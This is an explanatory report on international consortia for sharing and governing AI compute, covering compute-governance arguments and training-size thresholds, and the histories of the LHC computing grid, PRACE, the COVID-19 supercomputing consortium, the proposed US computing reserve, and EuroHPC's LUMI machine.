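# International consortia for governing access to AI compute: what has been tried and what was learned

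## What a compute consortium is and what it decides

A compute consortium is a group of states, research institutions or companies that jointly fund, own, lend or set rules for computing power while remaining separate bodies. Some consortia own supercomputers that their members bought together. Others lend out members' spare machine time, or promise to buy time in a data centre that a company has not built yet. Governments take an interest because the largest AI models need more computing power than most countries can pay for alone, and because computing power is one of the few inputs to AI that people can physically count, lock up or switch off.

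"Compute" means computing power. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) defines it broadly as the services, hardware and infrastructure that computational operations need. In AI, it usually means the specialised data-centre chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that train and run models. Shared facilities grant time in GPU-hours, each equal to one AI chip working for one hour. The size of a training run is measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train the model. Producing one answer with a finished model takes far less compute than training it, but popular models produce so many answers that running them takes up most of the world's AI compute.

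### Why compute is a point of control

Making an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. "Compute governance" means rules on who may obtain or use large amounts of compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for it, based on four properties of compute.

A large AI cluster is detectable because it holds tens of thousands of chips, draws as much power as a town, and sits in a building that needs permits, cooling and a grid connection. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can easily copy them once they are published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

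Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, while nobody has a comparable measure of talent. The supply chain is narrow as well. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for such chips in 2020, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market in data-centre GPUs. Those market shares are some years old, and Sastry and colleagues expected that they could shift. They rate compute "high" on all four properties and no other input "high" on any.

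The argument's acknowledged weakness is that a satellite photograph can show that a data centre exists, but not what its chips are doing. To learn that, a regulator needs the owner to keep records and hand them over, and must separate AI work from everything else on the same machines. Because use is harder to observe than capacity, verification (checking a holder's claims about where its compute is and what it does, without relying on trust) is a field of its own.

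Laws often use the size of a training run as a stand-in for how capable, and so how risky, a model is. This is another difficulty, and it has grown since 2024 because better algorithms get the same capability from less compute. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. 机器之心's Chinese-language article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at exactly 10²⁶. It also reports a prediction by Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above that figure.

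*backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute. The worry has merit, because the smaller the necessary run, the more clusters could host it unobserved. One reply fairly noted that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. The disclosure therefore weakens the case for a legal threshold based on the size of a single training run more than the case for tracking who holds the chips.

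### Why few countries can afford much of it

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models (those at or near the highest capability reached so far) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, the industry's standard unit of comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, which is less than half that size, cost $35 billion.

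Public programmes are small by comparison. EuroHPC, the European programme of jointly owned supercomputers, has about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. The United States has more AI compute than any other country, but its main scheme for giving academics access to it is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot. Nagar and Eaves calculate that the pilot amounted to roughly 5,000 H100s in 2025, one three-hundredth of Colossus 2.

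Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries combined. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned around 71% of the total at the end of 2025.

A country without AI chips can rent them. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a large rental market exists. But Sastry and colleagues warn that relying on data centres that foreigners own or host can expose a country to espionage, sabotage, price rises and political interference. Joint ownership offers some protection, but a shared machine's portion of world capacity shrinks as others add chips. World AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according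 to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, a machine with 1% of the world's capacity has 0.3% a year later, so a consortium that buys only once soon holds a very small share.

### What is and is not a consortium

In a national programme, one government sets the rules, however many partners it brings in. NAIRR has 26 corporate and non-profit partners and receives donations from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, but it is a US programme for American researchers. China's National Integrated Computing Power Network, which dates from 2021, links data centres across the country under state direction.

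The two parties to a bilateral deal agree on the number of chips, the price and the conditions when they sign, and usually no joint body exists afterwards to make new decisions. A treaty body's members are states, and its rules bind them in international law. For example, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons oversees what its members do with certain chemicals, without needing to pool them.

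Compute consortia overlap with treaty arrangements, since states can also create a shared facility by treaty. A workable test is whether several independent members continue to decide together who gets GPU time or what the terms of access are.

### Four decisions

Every compute consortium has to decide who pays, who may join, who allocates computing time and who checks how it is used. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024), which surveys mostly national schemes and draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, shows that the answers vary widely.

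A consortium can get money from public budgets, agreements with companies or charges on users. Members can also contribute machine time, staff or data instead of cash. Credits from a big cloud company are the quickest help to arrange because nobody has to build anything, but Sastry and colleagues warn that these credits can entrench the companies that give them.

Joining a consortium can mean gaining a say in its decisions or gaining the right to apply for computing time. Schemes restrict applicants by nationality, size, public or private status, or scientific merit. The Swiss AI Initiative, for example, is a national scheme that distributes time on the Alps supercomputer. Its 2026 call for large projects is open to researchers from Europe and beyond, but each team needs a key participant from the ETH domain, the group of Swiss federal institutes that includes EPFL, according to EPFL's *Swiss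 AI Initiative*.

Allocation is the procedure that determines which applicants get computing time and how much. A panel may rank proposals, each member may hand out its own share, or time may be allocated through a market. EuroHPC mixes methods, reserving half its time for researchers based in the EU and leaving the rest to its member states. The procedure also affects how soon applicants can get time. The Swiss call for large projects opens twice a year; the one that opened on 3 August 2026 required full proposals by 14 September, for projects of one year. This schedule suits university laboratories well enough, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said that AI companies often need time on demand and do poorly when they have to bid for it.

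Checking is the least developed of the four. The most common conditions of use require researchers to publish their results openly and adopt particular licences. Restrictions on later commercial use are rare. Publication lets outsiders see a project's results, but only afterwards, and it does not guarantee that the researchers ran the job they proposed.

### Two aims under one name

Compute governance includes both widening access to compute and limiting or monitoring its use. By early 2024 governments were already doing both. They widened access by building public machines and subsidising computing time for researchers. They limited access through export controls, such as the US rules of October 2022 that barred sales of the most relevant chips to Chinese organisations. The US also monitored use through Executive Order 14110, which required US developers to notify the government of training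 runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Most working schemes for sharing compute were set up to provide access. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that they aimed to support scientific research, AI research outside the big companies, strategic technology and domestic industry. Its survey lists safety requirements as one possible condition of use, not as a reason for having the scheme. Limits on compute have come mainly from single governments acting under their own laws. Sastry and colleagues sketch some limits that would need several parties, including an international registry of AI chips and a system in which a risky training run could start only if more than one party consented. They offer these as ideas to explore, and disagree on which would be desirable.

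In principle, one consortium could both grant access to compute and restrain frontier development, because whoever grants computing time can also refuse it. But it could only refuse those who need to apply. Companies with their own data centres don't, and five of them hold most of the world's AI compute. To restrain frontier development, a consortium would need to include those companies or their governments, or have some control over the supply of chips.

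### What half a million GPU-hours buys

The Swiss call for large projects is for requests above 500,000 GPU-hours, which makes that figure a realistic example of a generous public grant. It equals 500 chips running for about six weeks. To convert it into FLOP, assume chips of the H100 class, with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and assume that training puts 40% of that peak to use, or 4×10¹⁴. Assume too that every hour goes into one training run, with nothing lost to failed jobs or preliminary experiments, which flatters the result. Then:

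500,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4×10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 7×10²³ FLOP

If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the European Union's AI Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its provider. The grant is about one fourteenth of that threshold. The largest publicly known training run in 2026 is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, some 700 times the grant. Figures for other frontier models are scarce because developers usually keep them secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) notes.

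| Amount of compute | FLOP | Million GPU-hours at the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| One large public grant | 7×10²³ | 0.5 |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 7 |
| Everything the Swiss AI Initiative planned to distribute in 2026 | 1.4–2.9×10²⁵ | 10–20 |
| Ceiling for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 70 |
| Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ | 350 |

A well-funded national pool could thus cross the EU threshold if it used a full year of its compute time on a single model, and it would need three and a half to seven years to reach 10²⁶. Colossus 2, at full capacity, performs 500,000 H100-hours of computation in twenty minutes. The conversion is rough because newer chips do more in an hour than an H100, but correcting for this could not plausibly close a gap of several hundredfold.

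The grant can still be useful. The Ada Lovelace Institute heard that most researchers and start-ups need small clusters of GPUs for development work, along with software and people who know how to run them. A consortium can do a great deal to widen access at one thousandth of frontier scale, but that isn't enough to give it a say over frontier models.

### How to tell whether one has worked

Governments like to announce capacity, so the simplest measure of a consortium is how many GPU-hours users received, rather than how many were pledged or how many chips are on order. This doesn't measure the work completed, because users may lack the data or engineers to make use of their hours. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubts that hardware alone will produce much innovation.

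Who receives the computing time also matters. A grant adds little for a laboratory that would otherwise have rented the same chips, but it may determine whether one with no budget can do the work at all. The consortium must also survive after the pilot, when donors lose interest and machines need replacing. In 2024 Britain cancelled a supercomputer worth about £900 million, even though the project had only one government behind it and no partners to keep in agreement.

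Schemes that claim to govern use are measured here by the control they have exercised, meaning applications refused on safety or security grounds, jobs stopped and users inspected. A right of inspection in the founding documents is weak evidence of control until someone has carried out an inspection.

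## Pooled computing for science and for COVID-19, 2002 to 2022

Scientists were pooling computers across borders well before large language models existed. Three of their arrangements are worth comparing with today's AI consortia: the network that processes data from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the European supercomputing partnership PRACE, and the consortium that gave COVID-19 researchers access to computers from 2020. Each got computing time to people who could use it. But only some of what they learned applies to AI, because their members mostly wanted the same results and had little to fear from how the others used the machines.

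### The physics grid and its yearly pledges

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), whose detectors produce far more data than CERN's own computers can process. In 2000 CERN began reviewing the experiments' computing needs. Its Council, which represents the member states, approved a shared computing project on 20 September 2001, according to a draft agreement by CERN. The project's first phase developed and tested the technology, and the second deployed it as the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), in which software links separately owned data centres so that physicists can use them together.

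Tier 0 of the grid is CERN's own data centre. Tier-1 centres are large computing farms that can also store data long-term, and Tier-2 centres are attached to research institutions, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Serbia joins international group handling CERN's Large Hadron Collider*. In 2008, the year the collider first ran, CERN supplied less than 20% of the capacity and 140 Tier-2 sites supplied about half, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Powerful Grid Set to Handle Collider Data* (2008). Eleven Tier-1 centres supplied the rest, bringing the total to about 150 centres in 33 countries.

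The grid has kept growing. *Project Status Report* (Bird, 2012) lists 49 signatories from 35 countries in April 2012. Data Center Dynamics gives a figure of 40 countries at the time Serbia joined. CERN's *Serbia joins the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid* reports that the Serbian state data centre is to become a Tier-1 member. The list of Tier-1 centres in WLCG's *Sample MoU* dates from June 2026, almost 25 years after the Council's vote, and few compute consortia have lasted as long.

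Members sign a memorandum of understanding that states their intentions but is not legally binding. Each centre contributes in kind, pledging an amount of computing and storage for the year while continuing to own and pay for its machines. Tier-2 sites join in groups called federations. According to WLCG's *New MoU Preparation*, a new federation must supply its pledge and name its funding agency and its Collaboration Board representative before WLCG drafts an agreement. WLCG publishes each centre's pledge.

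Representatives of the funding agencies meet each April and October as the Computing Resources Review Board. WLCG's *Status of Resources and Financial Plan* (2011), a typical paper for that board, sets out what the centres supplied, what they had pledged and what the experiments required. The other agencies can therefore see when one falls short, usually within months. A separate Scrutiny Group examines the experiments' requests, which matters because physicists tend to ask for more than they need.

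The board can't do much more than that. In 2008, with the collider about to start, WLCG (2008) recorded in its minutes that funding agencies were being pressed to meet that year's pledges. WLCG's *Status of Resources and Financial Plan* (2008) reports that the next round of pledging led to a proposal to change the memorandum's timetable. Pledges therefore needed follow-up even among physicists with a new collider to look forward to. The pressure has force because the agencies pay for physicists as well as computers, so an agency that withholds capacity slows down experiments its own scientists work on.

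It has helped the grid to last that the memorandum's main text stays fixed, while everything likely to change, such as the lists of centres and the pledges, sits in annexes. Otherwise, dozens of signatories would have to renegotiate the founding text whenever a data centre closed. At a meeting in Hamburg in May 2024, members heard that they were free, and even obliged, to update the annexes regularly, but that changing the main text could take a long round of signatures and "must be avoided", according to Meinhard (2024), in *Collaboration Board Meeting*. WLCG has since set aside several annexes that were no longer needed, including a deployment schedule for 2006 to 2008.

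### PRACE and the hosts' bill

While the grid combines many ordinary data centres, PRACE, the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe, shared a handful of very large supercomputers. It also used the term "Tier-0" for these machines, but with a different meaning. Under the definition in CORDIS's *Pan-European High Performance Computing infrastructure and services (PRACE)*, a Tier-0 machine had to devote a significant fraction of its time to European users and exceed a minimum speed that the consortium would reset from time to time.

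Only a few members could provide such machines. According to PRACE, the first hosting countries, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, supplied resources worth up to €400 million between 2010 and 2015. Switzerland became the fifth host in 2016, and by then there were seven machines. All 26 members paid an annual fee, many added time on their national computers, and the European Union gave grants for PRACE's project work. The members included countries outside the EU, such as Switzerland and Turkey.

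Researchers applied for time in regular calls, and reviewers ranked the proposals on scientific merit. A single review covered all the large machines. These calls accounted for most of the time allocated, and PRACE still described them that way in the project phase that began in May 2019. Researchers could apply even if their country neither owned a supercomputer nor had paid for one.

PRACE's four original hosts each contributed up to €20 million a year on average, and reviewers then decided whose researchers would benefit. Countries with strong computational scientists but no large machine got the best bargain, since their researchers could win computing time worth far more than the country's fee. This arrangement makes scientific sense because the best projects get the best computers, but it is harder to explain to a hosting country's finance ministry, particularly when that country's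 researchers have just lost an allocation round.

When the first five-year commitment ended, the members had to settle who should pay for other countries' use. *PRACE2*, published by the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca, says the members "thoroughly discussed" the funding model for the second programme, which probably understates their disagreement. Under the new model, "general partners" (members without a Tier-0 machine) contributed alongside the five hosts. Austria, Finland, Greece and Ireland were among those that did. The EU continued to pay only for specific activities. PRACE kept its single peer review, so the new funding model did not change who selected projects.

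PRACE didn't change ownership either. Every large machine still belonged to one country, which could decide at its next purchase how much time, if any, to offer its neighbours. EuroHPC, which took over the provision of Europe's largest shared machines, co-owns them. PRACE's experience suggests that co-ownership was attractive because a general partner that pays towards a machine will want a claim on it that survives a change of government in the host country.

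### Supercomputers for COVID-19

PRACE had long planned a fast-track procedure for crises, and used it in early 2020 to give COVID-19 researchers free computing time on condition that they shared their results (Medical Xpress, 2021). In the United States, companies, laboratories and agencies were each starting their own efforts. IBM wanted to combine them and took the idea to the White House in mid-March.

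Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium*, tell the story from the inside, since they helped to run it. Their dates, with one addition from a timeline by NSF, the US National Science Foundation, show the pace:

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–12 March | IBM and supercomputing specialists begin discussions |
| 17 March | IBM approaches the White House science office |
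| 22 March | President Trump announces the consortium |
| 24 March | First proposal arrives |
| 26 March | First project starts |
| 15 April | 50 proposals received |
| 9 May | 100 proposals received |
| 15 May | 50 projects active |

The founders saved time by having members accept a statement of intent instead of signing formal legal agreements with one another. Members would provide machines and expertise free of charge, at their own risk, without liability to each other and without trying to restrict each other. The founders also used an existing NSF application system instead of building their own. It already handled nearly 2,000 requests for supercomputer time a year, and its operators adapted it over a weekend.

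Volunteer scientists reviewed each proposal for its potential benefit, technical feasibility, need for a supercomputer, team experience and estimated demand for computing time. If they recommended it, a matching committee of people from the organisations supplying machines looked for a suitable machine, starting with the one the researcher had requested. The researcher then went through the host's usual approval procedure and signed the host's own agreement, which was the only real contract anyone had to sign. This gave each host the final say over who used its machine. The organisers expected this last step to be slow, but hosts gave the requests priority and it typically took a day or two.

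The founding members included IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NASA, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the US Department of Energy, which then operated the two most powerful supercomputers in the world. Membership grew to 43. The foreign members came from Japan, South Korea, Britain, Sweden and Switzerland, and the consortium cooperated with PRACE and with an Australian initiative. The White House science office vetted requests to join. No Chinese or Russian centre was a member, although both countries had signed up to the physics grid.

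The capacity on offer rose quickly, from 300 petaflops at the start (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second) to at least 485 when Japan's Fugaku, then the fastest supercomputer, joined that summer, according to Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020). It eventually passed 600 petaflops and included more than 50,000 GPUs. This is modest by 2026 standards. All those GPUs were older and slower than the H100, and even the same number of H100s would amount to one thirtieth of Colossus 2.

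The consortium was set up to distribute computing time, but nobody knows with any confidence how much researchers received. There was no time to connect its members' machines to a common accounting system, and Brase and colleagues regret the loss of usage data.

The consortium reviewed more than 200 proposals and supported over 115. By the end of 2021 the projects had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products. A team at the University of Tennessee screened compounds on the Summit supercomputer and Google's cloud, and laboratory tests then identified three already approved drugs that inhibited the live virus. Researchers at Duke University simulated the air flow in a ventilator shared by patients with different lungs, and applied to the US drug regulator for emergency authorisation. A group in San Diego published county-level forecasts of hospital demand on a California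 state website.

Brase and colleagues describe the consortium's direct effect on the pandemic as "mixed". The projects closest to patients, which could have helped soonest, did less well than basic research on the virus. Medical teams had less experience with supercomputers, patient data came with restrictions, and the consortium had weak links to the hospitals and agencies handling the emergency. The organisers later concentrated on projects that could have an effect within six months.

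The amount of computing the consortium added is also hard to measure, because several members were already helping before it existed. Google had offered $20 million in cloud credits, the NSF had opened its machines to COVID-19 research on 5 March, and the Department of Energy's laboratories were already working on the virus. Some of the 115 projects would surely have found a machine anyway. The consortium itself added a single place to apply and a committee that knew which machine suited which problem. These probably helped outsiders more than established users.

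The organisers' advice to their successors is mostly administrative. They recommend using existing procedures, keeping a permanent staff to handle applications, getting advance permission to use government machines, and involving the health and emergency agencies from the start. They also wanted a way to support confidential commercial work. Without formal agreements on intellectual property, the consortium could accept only research that would be openly published, and they think this limited how much it could help private companies developing treatments.

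The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a US government blueprint for a successor, acknowledges that diverting machines to provide free computing time for COVID-19 research delayed other science and greatly increased the workload of the staff who ran the machines.

### The proposed National Strategic Computing Reserve

The blueprint proposed organising a reserve of computers before the next crisis, modelled on the US Merchant Marine, whose civilian ships and sailors the military can call on in wartime. Government laboratories, universities and companies would sign agreements in advance to provide machines in an emergency. A programme office would set the conditions for activating the reserve, manage applications and run at least one exercise a year. A separate federal body would approve the activation and the policies for allocating computing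 time.

The office would cost about $2 million a year and the shared software platform another $2 million. The largest expense would be spare capacity. The Council estimated that agencies would need 20% more computing power than they otherwise used, so an agency spending $100 million a year on machines would need another $20 million. The extra machines would do ordinary research in normal times. When the reserve was activated, providers would give up a much larger share of their computing power than 20%.

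A public request for ideas on the proposal drew only seven responses, one of them from the COVID-19 consortium's own executive committee. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a founding member of the consortium, argued that providers should not be able to opt out if their machines matched an identified need. That would have been a big change from the consortium, whose members had promised not to restrict each other.

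The reserve was still only a plan nearly three years later, in June 2024, when the National Science and Technology Council's *FY 2021–2023 Progress Report on Pioneering the Future Advanced Computing Ecosystem* (2024) described it as something officials had "envisioned". That August, 20 experts, mainly from government, met in Washington to discuss two hypothetical disasters, a leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) found that the participants had not settled how large a disaster should trigger the reserve, or whether it should support research or help emergency workers directly.

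Legal authority was a bigger obstacle than technology, even though the agencies involved all belonged to one government. Participants thought that, with enough effort, the agencies could make their systems work together fairly quickly. But getting permission to share those systems could take months and might require legislation or a presidential order, even during a crisis.

In March 2025 the DECIDE workshop (2025), a meeting on computing for emergency decisions, still found a "clear need to create and establish" the reserve. By then a pilot programme office existed, with a named manager. The workshop is the latest activity listed on the office's page at NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. The National Institutes of Health had joined the office, as the COVID-19 organisers had asked, but the other two agencies they had named, the Federal Emergency Management Agency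 and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were not listed as members. The proposal thus led to a small office and some exercises, but not to a reserve of computers that anyone could call up.

### How far the lessons carry over to AI

The physics grid's system of pledges would be hard to apply to AI compute. Bird's list of signatories in 2012 included the United States, China and Russia, as well as India and Pakistan. They could share computers because a rival gains almost nothing, commercially or militarily, from an extra hour spent reconstructing particle collisions. But a government that withholds a GPU-hour for AI can give it to a domestic company, and one that contributes it may be helping a foreign competitor. Embarrassment at a meeting twice a year would be a weak deterrent against withholding pledged hours, especially when chips were scarce and the pledges mattered most.

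The grid's reporting would still be worth copying. An AI consortium can publish what each member pledged alongside what it delivered even if the members don't trust one another, though distrustful members would want some way to check the figures. The separation between a fixed agreement and flexible annexes should transfer even more easily, because AI hardware changes faster than the memorandum's signatories could re-sign it.

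PRACE's peer review suits AI research that ends in a publication, but it works less well when the result is a product. Reviewers can judge which of two astrophysics proposals is better science, but if a German machine trains a model that a French start-up then sells, German taxpayers could reasonably ask who should get the revenue. The hosts' complaint would also be stronger, because AI chips have a large rental market and a host that gives time away can calculate the rental income it has lost. Scientific supercomputers were expensive too, but they had fewer paying customers.

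The COVID-19 consortium came together in a single week. Its founders could dispense with contracts because everyone faced the same emergency, members had volunteered and researchers had to publish. Without those conditions, the legal work would be necessary again. Companies would want to keep their models and data confidential, and the consortium had to exclude confidential work. Liability would also matter if a model trained on a member's machine later caused harm. The reserve's planners tried to do this legal work in advance, without an emergency and within one country, and got stuck on it. Negotiating an international AI consortium is likely to be harder still, so the COVID-19 consortium's single week is probably a poor guide to how long it would take.

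Computing power is most useful to people who already know how to use it, and this lesson applies almost unchanged to AI. The virus researchers had used supercomputers before and responded within days, while many medical teams needed data, software and advice as much as processors. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said much the same about small AI companies and researchers. A consortium that wants to reach newcomers has to pay for support staff, and should expect the first applications to come from laboratories that already use supercomputers.

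None of the three arrangements is much of a model for checking what users do. WLCG's accounts show how much computing a centre delivered, which is enough when the users are known physics collaborations. At PRACE and in the COVID-19 consortium, reviewers judged proposals before the work began, and users published their results afterwards. The most likely abuse was wasted computing time. With AI, someone could be granted computing time for a harmless project and use the same chips to train a model for cyberattacks, and neither reviewing the proposal nor accurately counting the hours would reveal it.

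The reserve's planners met a similar problem because they wanted it to handle cybersecurity, infrastructure protection and defence as well as open research. They concluded that the consortium's model was inadequate for such work. At the 2024 exercise, officials from agencies that must publish their data said they would struggle to share with agencies and companies that must keep theirs private, and those agencies and companies said they expected the same difficulty.

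## EuroHPC and LUMI: supercomputers owned jointly by states, 2018 to 2025

EuroHPC is the organisation through which the European Union and about 30 countries buy supercomputers together and divide the time on them. Under PRACE, reviewers decided whose researchers would benefit, but a country that helps pay for a EuroHPC machine gets a guaranteed share of it. Researchers across Europe compete only for the part that the EU paid for.

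The LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, is a useful example of joint ownership because eleven countries share it and several have published what they paid or received.

### A body that can own machines

EuroHPC is a "joint undertaking", a type of body that the EU treaties let the Union create for research. It has legal personality, so it can own a supercomputer, sign contracts and go to court, whereas the physics grid runs on a non-binding memorandum. Regulation 2018/1488 founded EuroHPC. In July 2021 the Council of the European Union replaced that law with *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), which keeps EuroHPC in existence until the end of 2033. Amendments added AI factories in 2024 and the much larger AI gigafactories in 2026.

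EuroHPC's public members are the European Union, represented by the European Commission, and the participating states, which are all 27 EU countries plus Iceland and Norway. Montenegro, North Macedonia, Switzerland and Turkey can also take part while they have an association agreement with one of the EU programmes that fund EuroHPC. Two industry associations are private members.

Under the regulation, the EU would contribute up to €3.08 billion for 2021 to 2027, the participating states were to match that amount, and private members were expected to contribute at least €900 million. Together these make up the €7 billion usually given as EuroHPC's budget. The private figure deserves some scepticism. According to Science|Business' *Joint undertakings have mixed success in securing private resources* (2024), EU auditors found that private members had made in-kind contributions of only €18.4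 million, or about 4% of the €420 million they had promised earlier.

If states or private members fail to pay, the Commission can reduce, suspend or end the EU's own contribution, though this would also hurt the members that had paid. The physics grid's board has no comparable sanction.

### Votes that follow the money

A Governing Board runs EuroHPC, with one representative for the Commission and one for each participating state. They have to seek consensus first. If that fails they vote, and the Commission casts half of all the votes as a single block, so nothing passes without it. The way the states divide the other half depends on the decision:

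| Decision | How the states' half is divided | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting members, the administrative budget, conditions for using the EU's share of time | Equally among participating states | The Commission and at least half of the states |
| The purchasing programme and the choice of sites | Among EU member states only | The Commission and 55% of those states, with 65% of their population |
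| Tenders for a particular machine, and its later transfer, sale or scrapping | In proportion to what each state contributed to that machine | 75% of all votes |

Norway can therefore vote on a machine it helped buy, but not on where EuroHPC puts the next one. Weighting votes by contribution also gives a large contributor a lot of power. Finland paid half of the states' contribution to LUMI. On a machine financed that way, the Commission and Finland would together hold exactly 75% of the votes, enough to decide without anyone else.

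Ownership and funding depend on how powerful the machine is. EuroHPC is the sole owner of its most powerful computers, and the EU covers up to half the cost of buying and running them. For mid-range machines, which may be up to ten times slower, the EU contributes at most 35%, and EuroHPC co-owns them with the states that pay the rest. In both cases, the EU's share of the computing time equals its share of the cost. The states that paid the rest get the remaining time and agree among themselves how to divide it.

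Every machine must be located in an EU member state. A state can bid to host one alone or form a hosting consortium with others, and a computing centre in the host state operates the machine on EuroHPC's behalf. Under the 2021 rules, a state that already hosted a large machine had to wait five years before bidding for another. This spread the machines around Europe but could also keep an experienced site out of the competition.

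### What LUMI's partners paid

In 2019 EuroHPC chose its first eight sites, in Bulgaria, Czechia, Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain. The Finnish bid came from a consortium of eight countries: Finland, Sweden, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Norway, Poland and Switzerland (Swedish Research Council, 2019). Estonia and Iceland had joined by late 2020. The Netherlands later became the eleventh member, according to CSC, the Finnish state-backed computing centre that operates LUMI.

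vyzkumne-infrastruktury.cz's *Czechia will gain access to one of the fastest supercomputers* (2020), from the Czech research infrastructure programme, put the expected cost of LUMI at about €200 million up to 2026, of which €140 million was for the computer itself. The EU would pay €100 million, Finland €50 million, and the nine other countries €50 million between them.

Some of those nine paid very little for the computing capacity they got. The Belgian region of Flanders contributed €3.5 million. VSC, the Flemish supercomputing centre, expected this to at least double the region's available computing capacity for five years, at much lower cost than building its own. Switzerland, which already had a leading national machine, set aside up to €10 million, according to HPCwire's *Switzerland contributing to one of the most competitive supercomputers in the world*.

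### From euros to machine time: Sweden's share

Sweden contributed about 3.5% of LUMI's funding, according to NAISS's *LUMI Sweden*, a page from the country's academic supercomputing organisation. If the total was €200 million, the calculation goes as follows:

- Sweden's payment was 3.5% of €200 million, or about €7 million.
- The states paid €100 million in all, so Sweden paid 7% of the states' half.
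- The states' half of the payment earned half of the machine's time, and 7% of one half is 3.5% of the whole machine.

A 3.5% share is equivalent to having all of LUMI for about 13 days a year, though no country takes over the whole machine. According to LUMI's *Resource allocation*, each project has an allocation of GPU-hours, CPU-hours and storage, and everyone's jobs go through the same queues on the same hardware. Sweden's first call, in 2021, was for LUMI's CPUs only. Karlsson (2021), in *LUMI as a National Resource*, calculated that Sweden's share was equal to about 7,000 CPU cores running continuously.

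Swedish researchers can also compete with the rest of Europe for time on the EU's half of LUMI, and whatever they win is added to Sweden's 3.5%. The consortium countries' payments therefore buy a guaranteed minimum of computing time.

A partner's share can shrink, however. The Swedish Research Council's *Large-scale computational resources* now gives Sweden's share as just over 3%. A likely reason is that the Netherlands joined. Under the 2021 regulation, a new partner cannot reduce the EU's share of the time, so the newcomer's hours have to come from the other states.

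Linking computing time to payment largely resolves the complaint of PRACE's hosts that they were paying for other countries' science. It helps less in a country with good researchers but little money, where researchers can compete for the EU's half of the time but have no national share to fall back on.

### How users get time

The EU's share is open to users in EU member states and in countries associated with the relevant EU programmes. The Governing Board can admit others in justified cases. Non-European teams can also use LUMI as partners in a project whose principal investigator works in the EU or an associated country.

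Public-sector researchers pay nothing. They apply through open calls, and reviewers judge the proposals much as they did at PRACE. Small and medium-sized companies can also get free time for their own innovation work, and larger companies can get it for research that certain EU programmes fund. Companies pay a market price for ordinary commercial use, which the regulation on EUR-Lex caps at 20% of the EU's share of each machine.

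Users who get free computing time must share what they learn under the EU's open-science rules, but the regulation exempts small companies doing private innovation. Unlike in the COVID-19 consortium, a start-up can therefore train a model on a EuroHPC machine and keep it secret.

The regulation also requires that use "shall focus on civilian applications", which prioritises civilian work without banning other uses. At the EU's request, EuroHPC's executive director must grant direct access in emergencies and in cases the EU considers essential for its security and defence. LUMI has its own reserve for urgent work, the "director's share", which can be used for national security or epidemic response.

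Each consortium country sets its own procedure for its national share. Sweden's allocation committee brought in reviewers from abroad, partly because Swedish scientists would otherwise be judging close colleagues. It also planned to use PRACE's application forms for the largest projects, so applicants could easily apply for time in the EU's half as well.

The wait for computing time depends heavily on the country and the type of project. For a Danish call in 2026, researchers had to apply by 10 March for time starting on 1 July, sixteen weeks later, according to SDU eScience's *First call for national HPC resources in 2026 is open*. Belgium had three cut-off dates that year, according to LUMI's *Call for resources open for Belgian researchers* (2026), and researchers who missed the one on 1 June had to wait until 5 October. Swedish academics can apply at any time for a small project to test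 their code, but LUMI's guidance for them describes this as preparation for a larger application.

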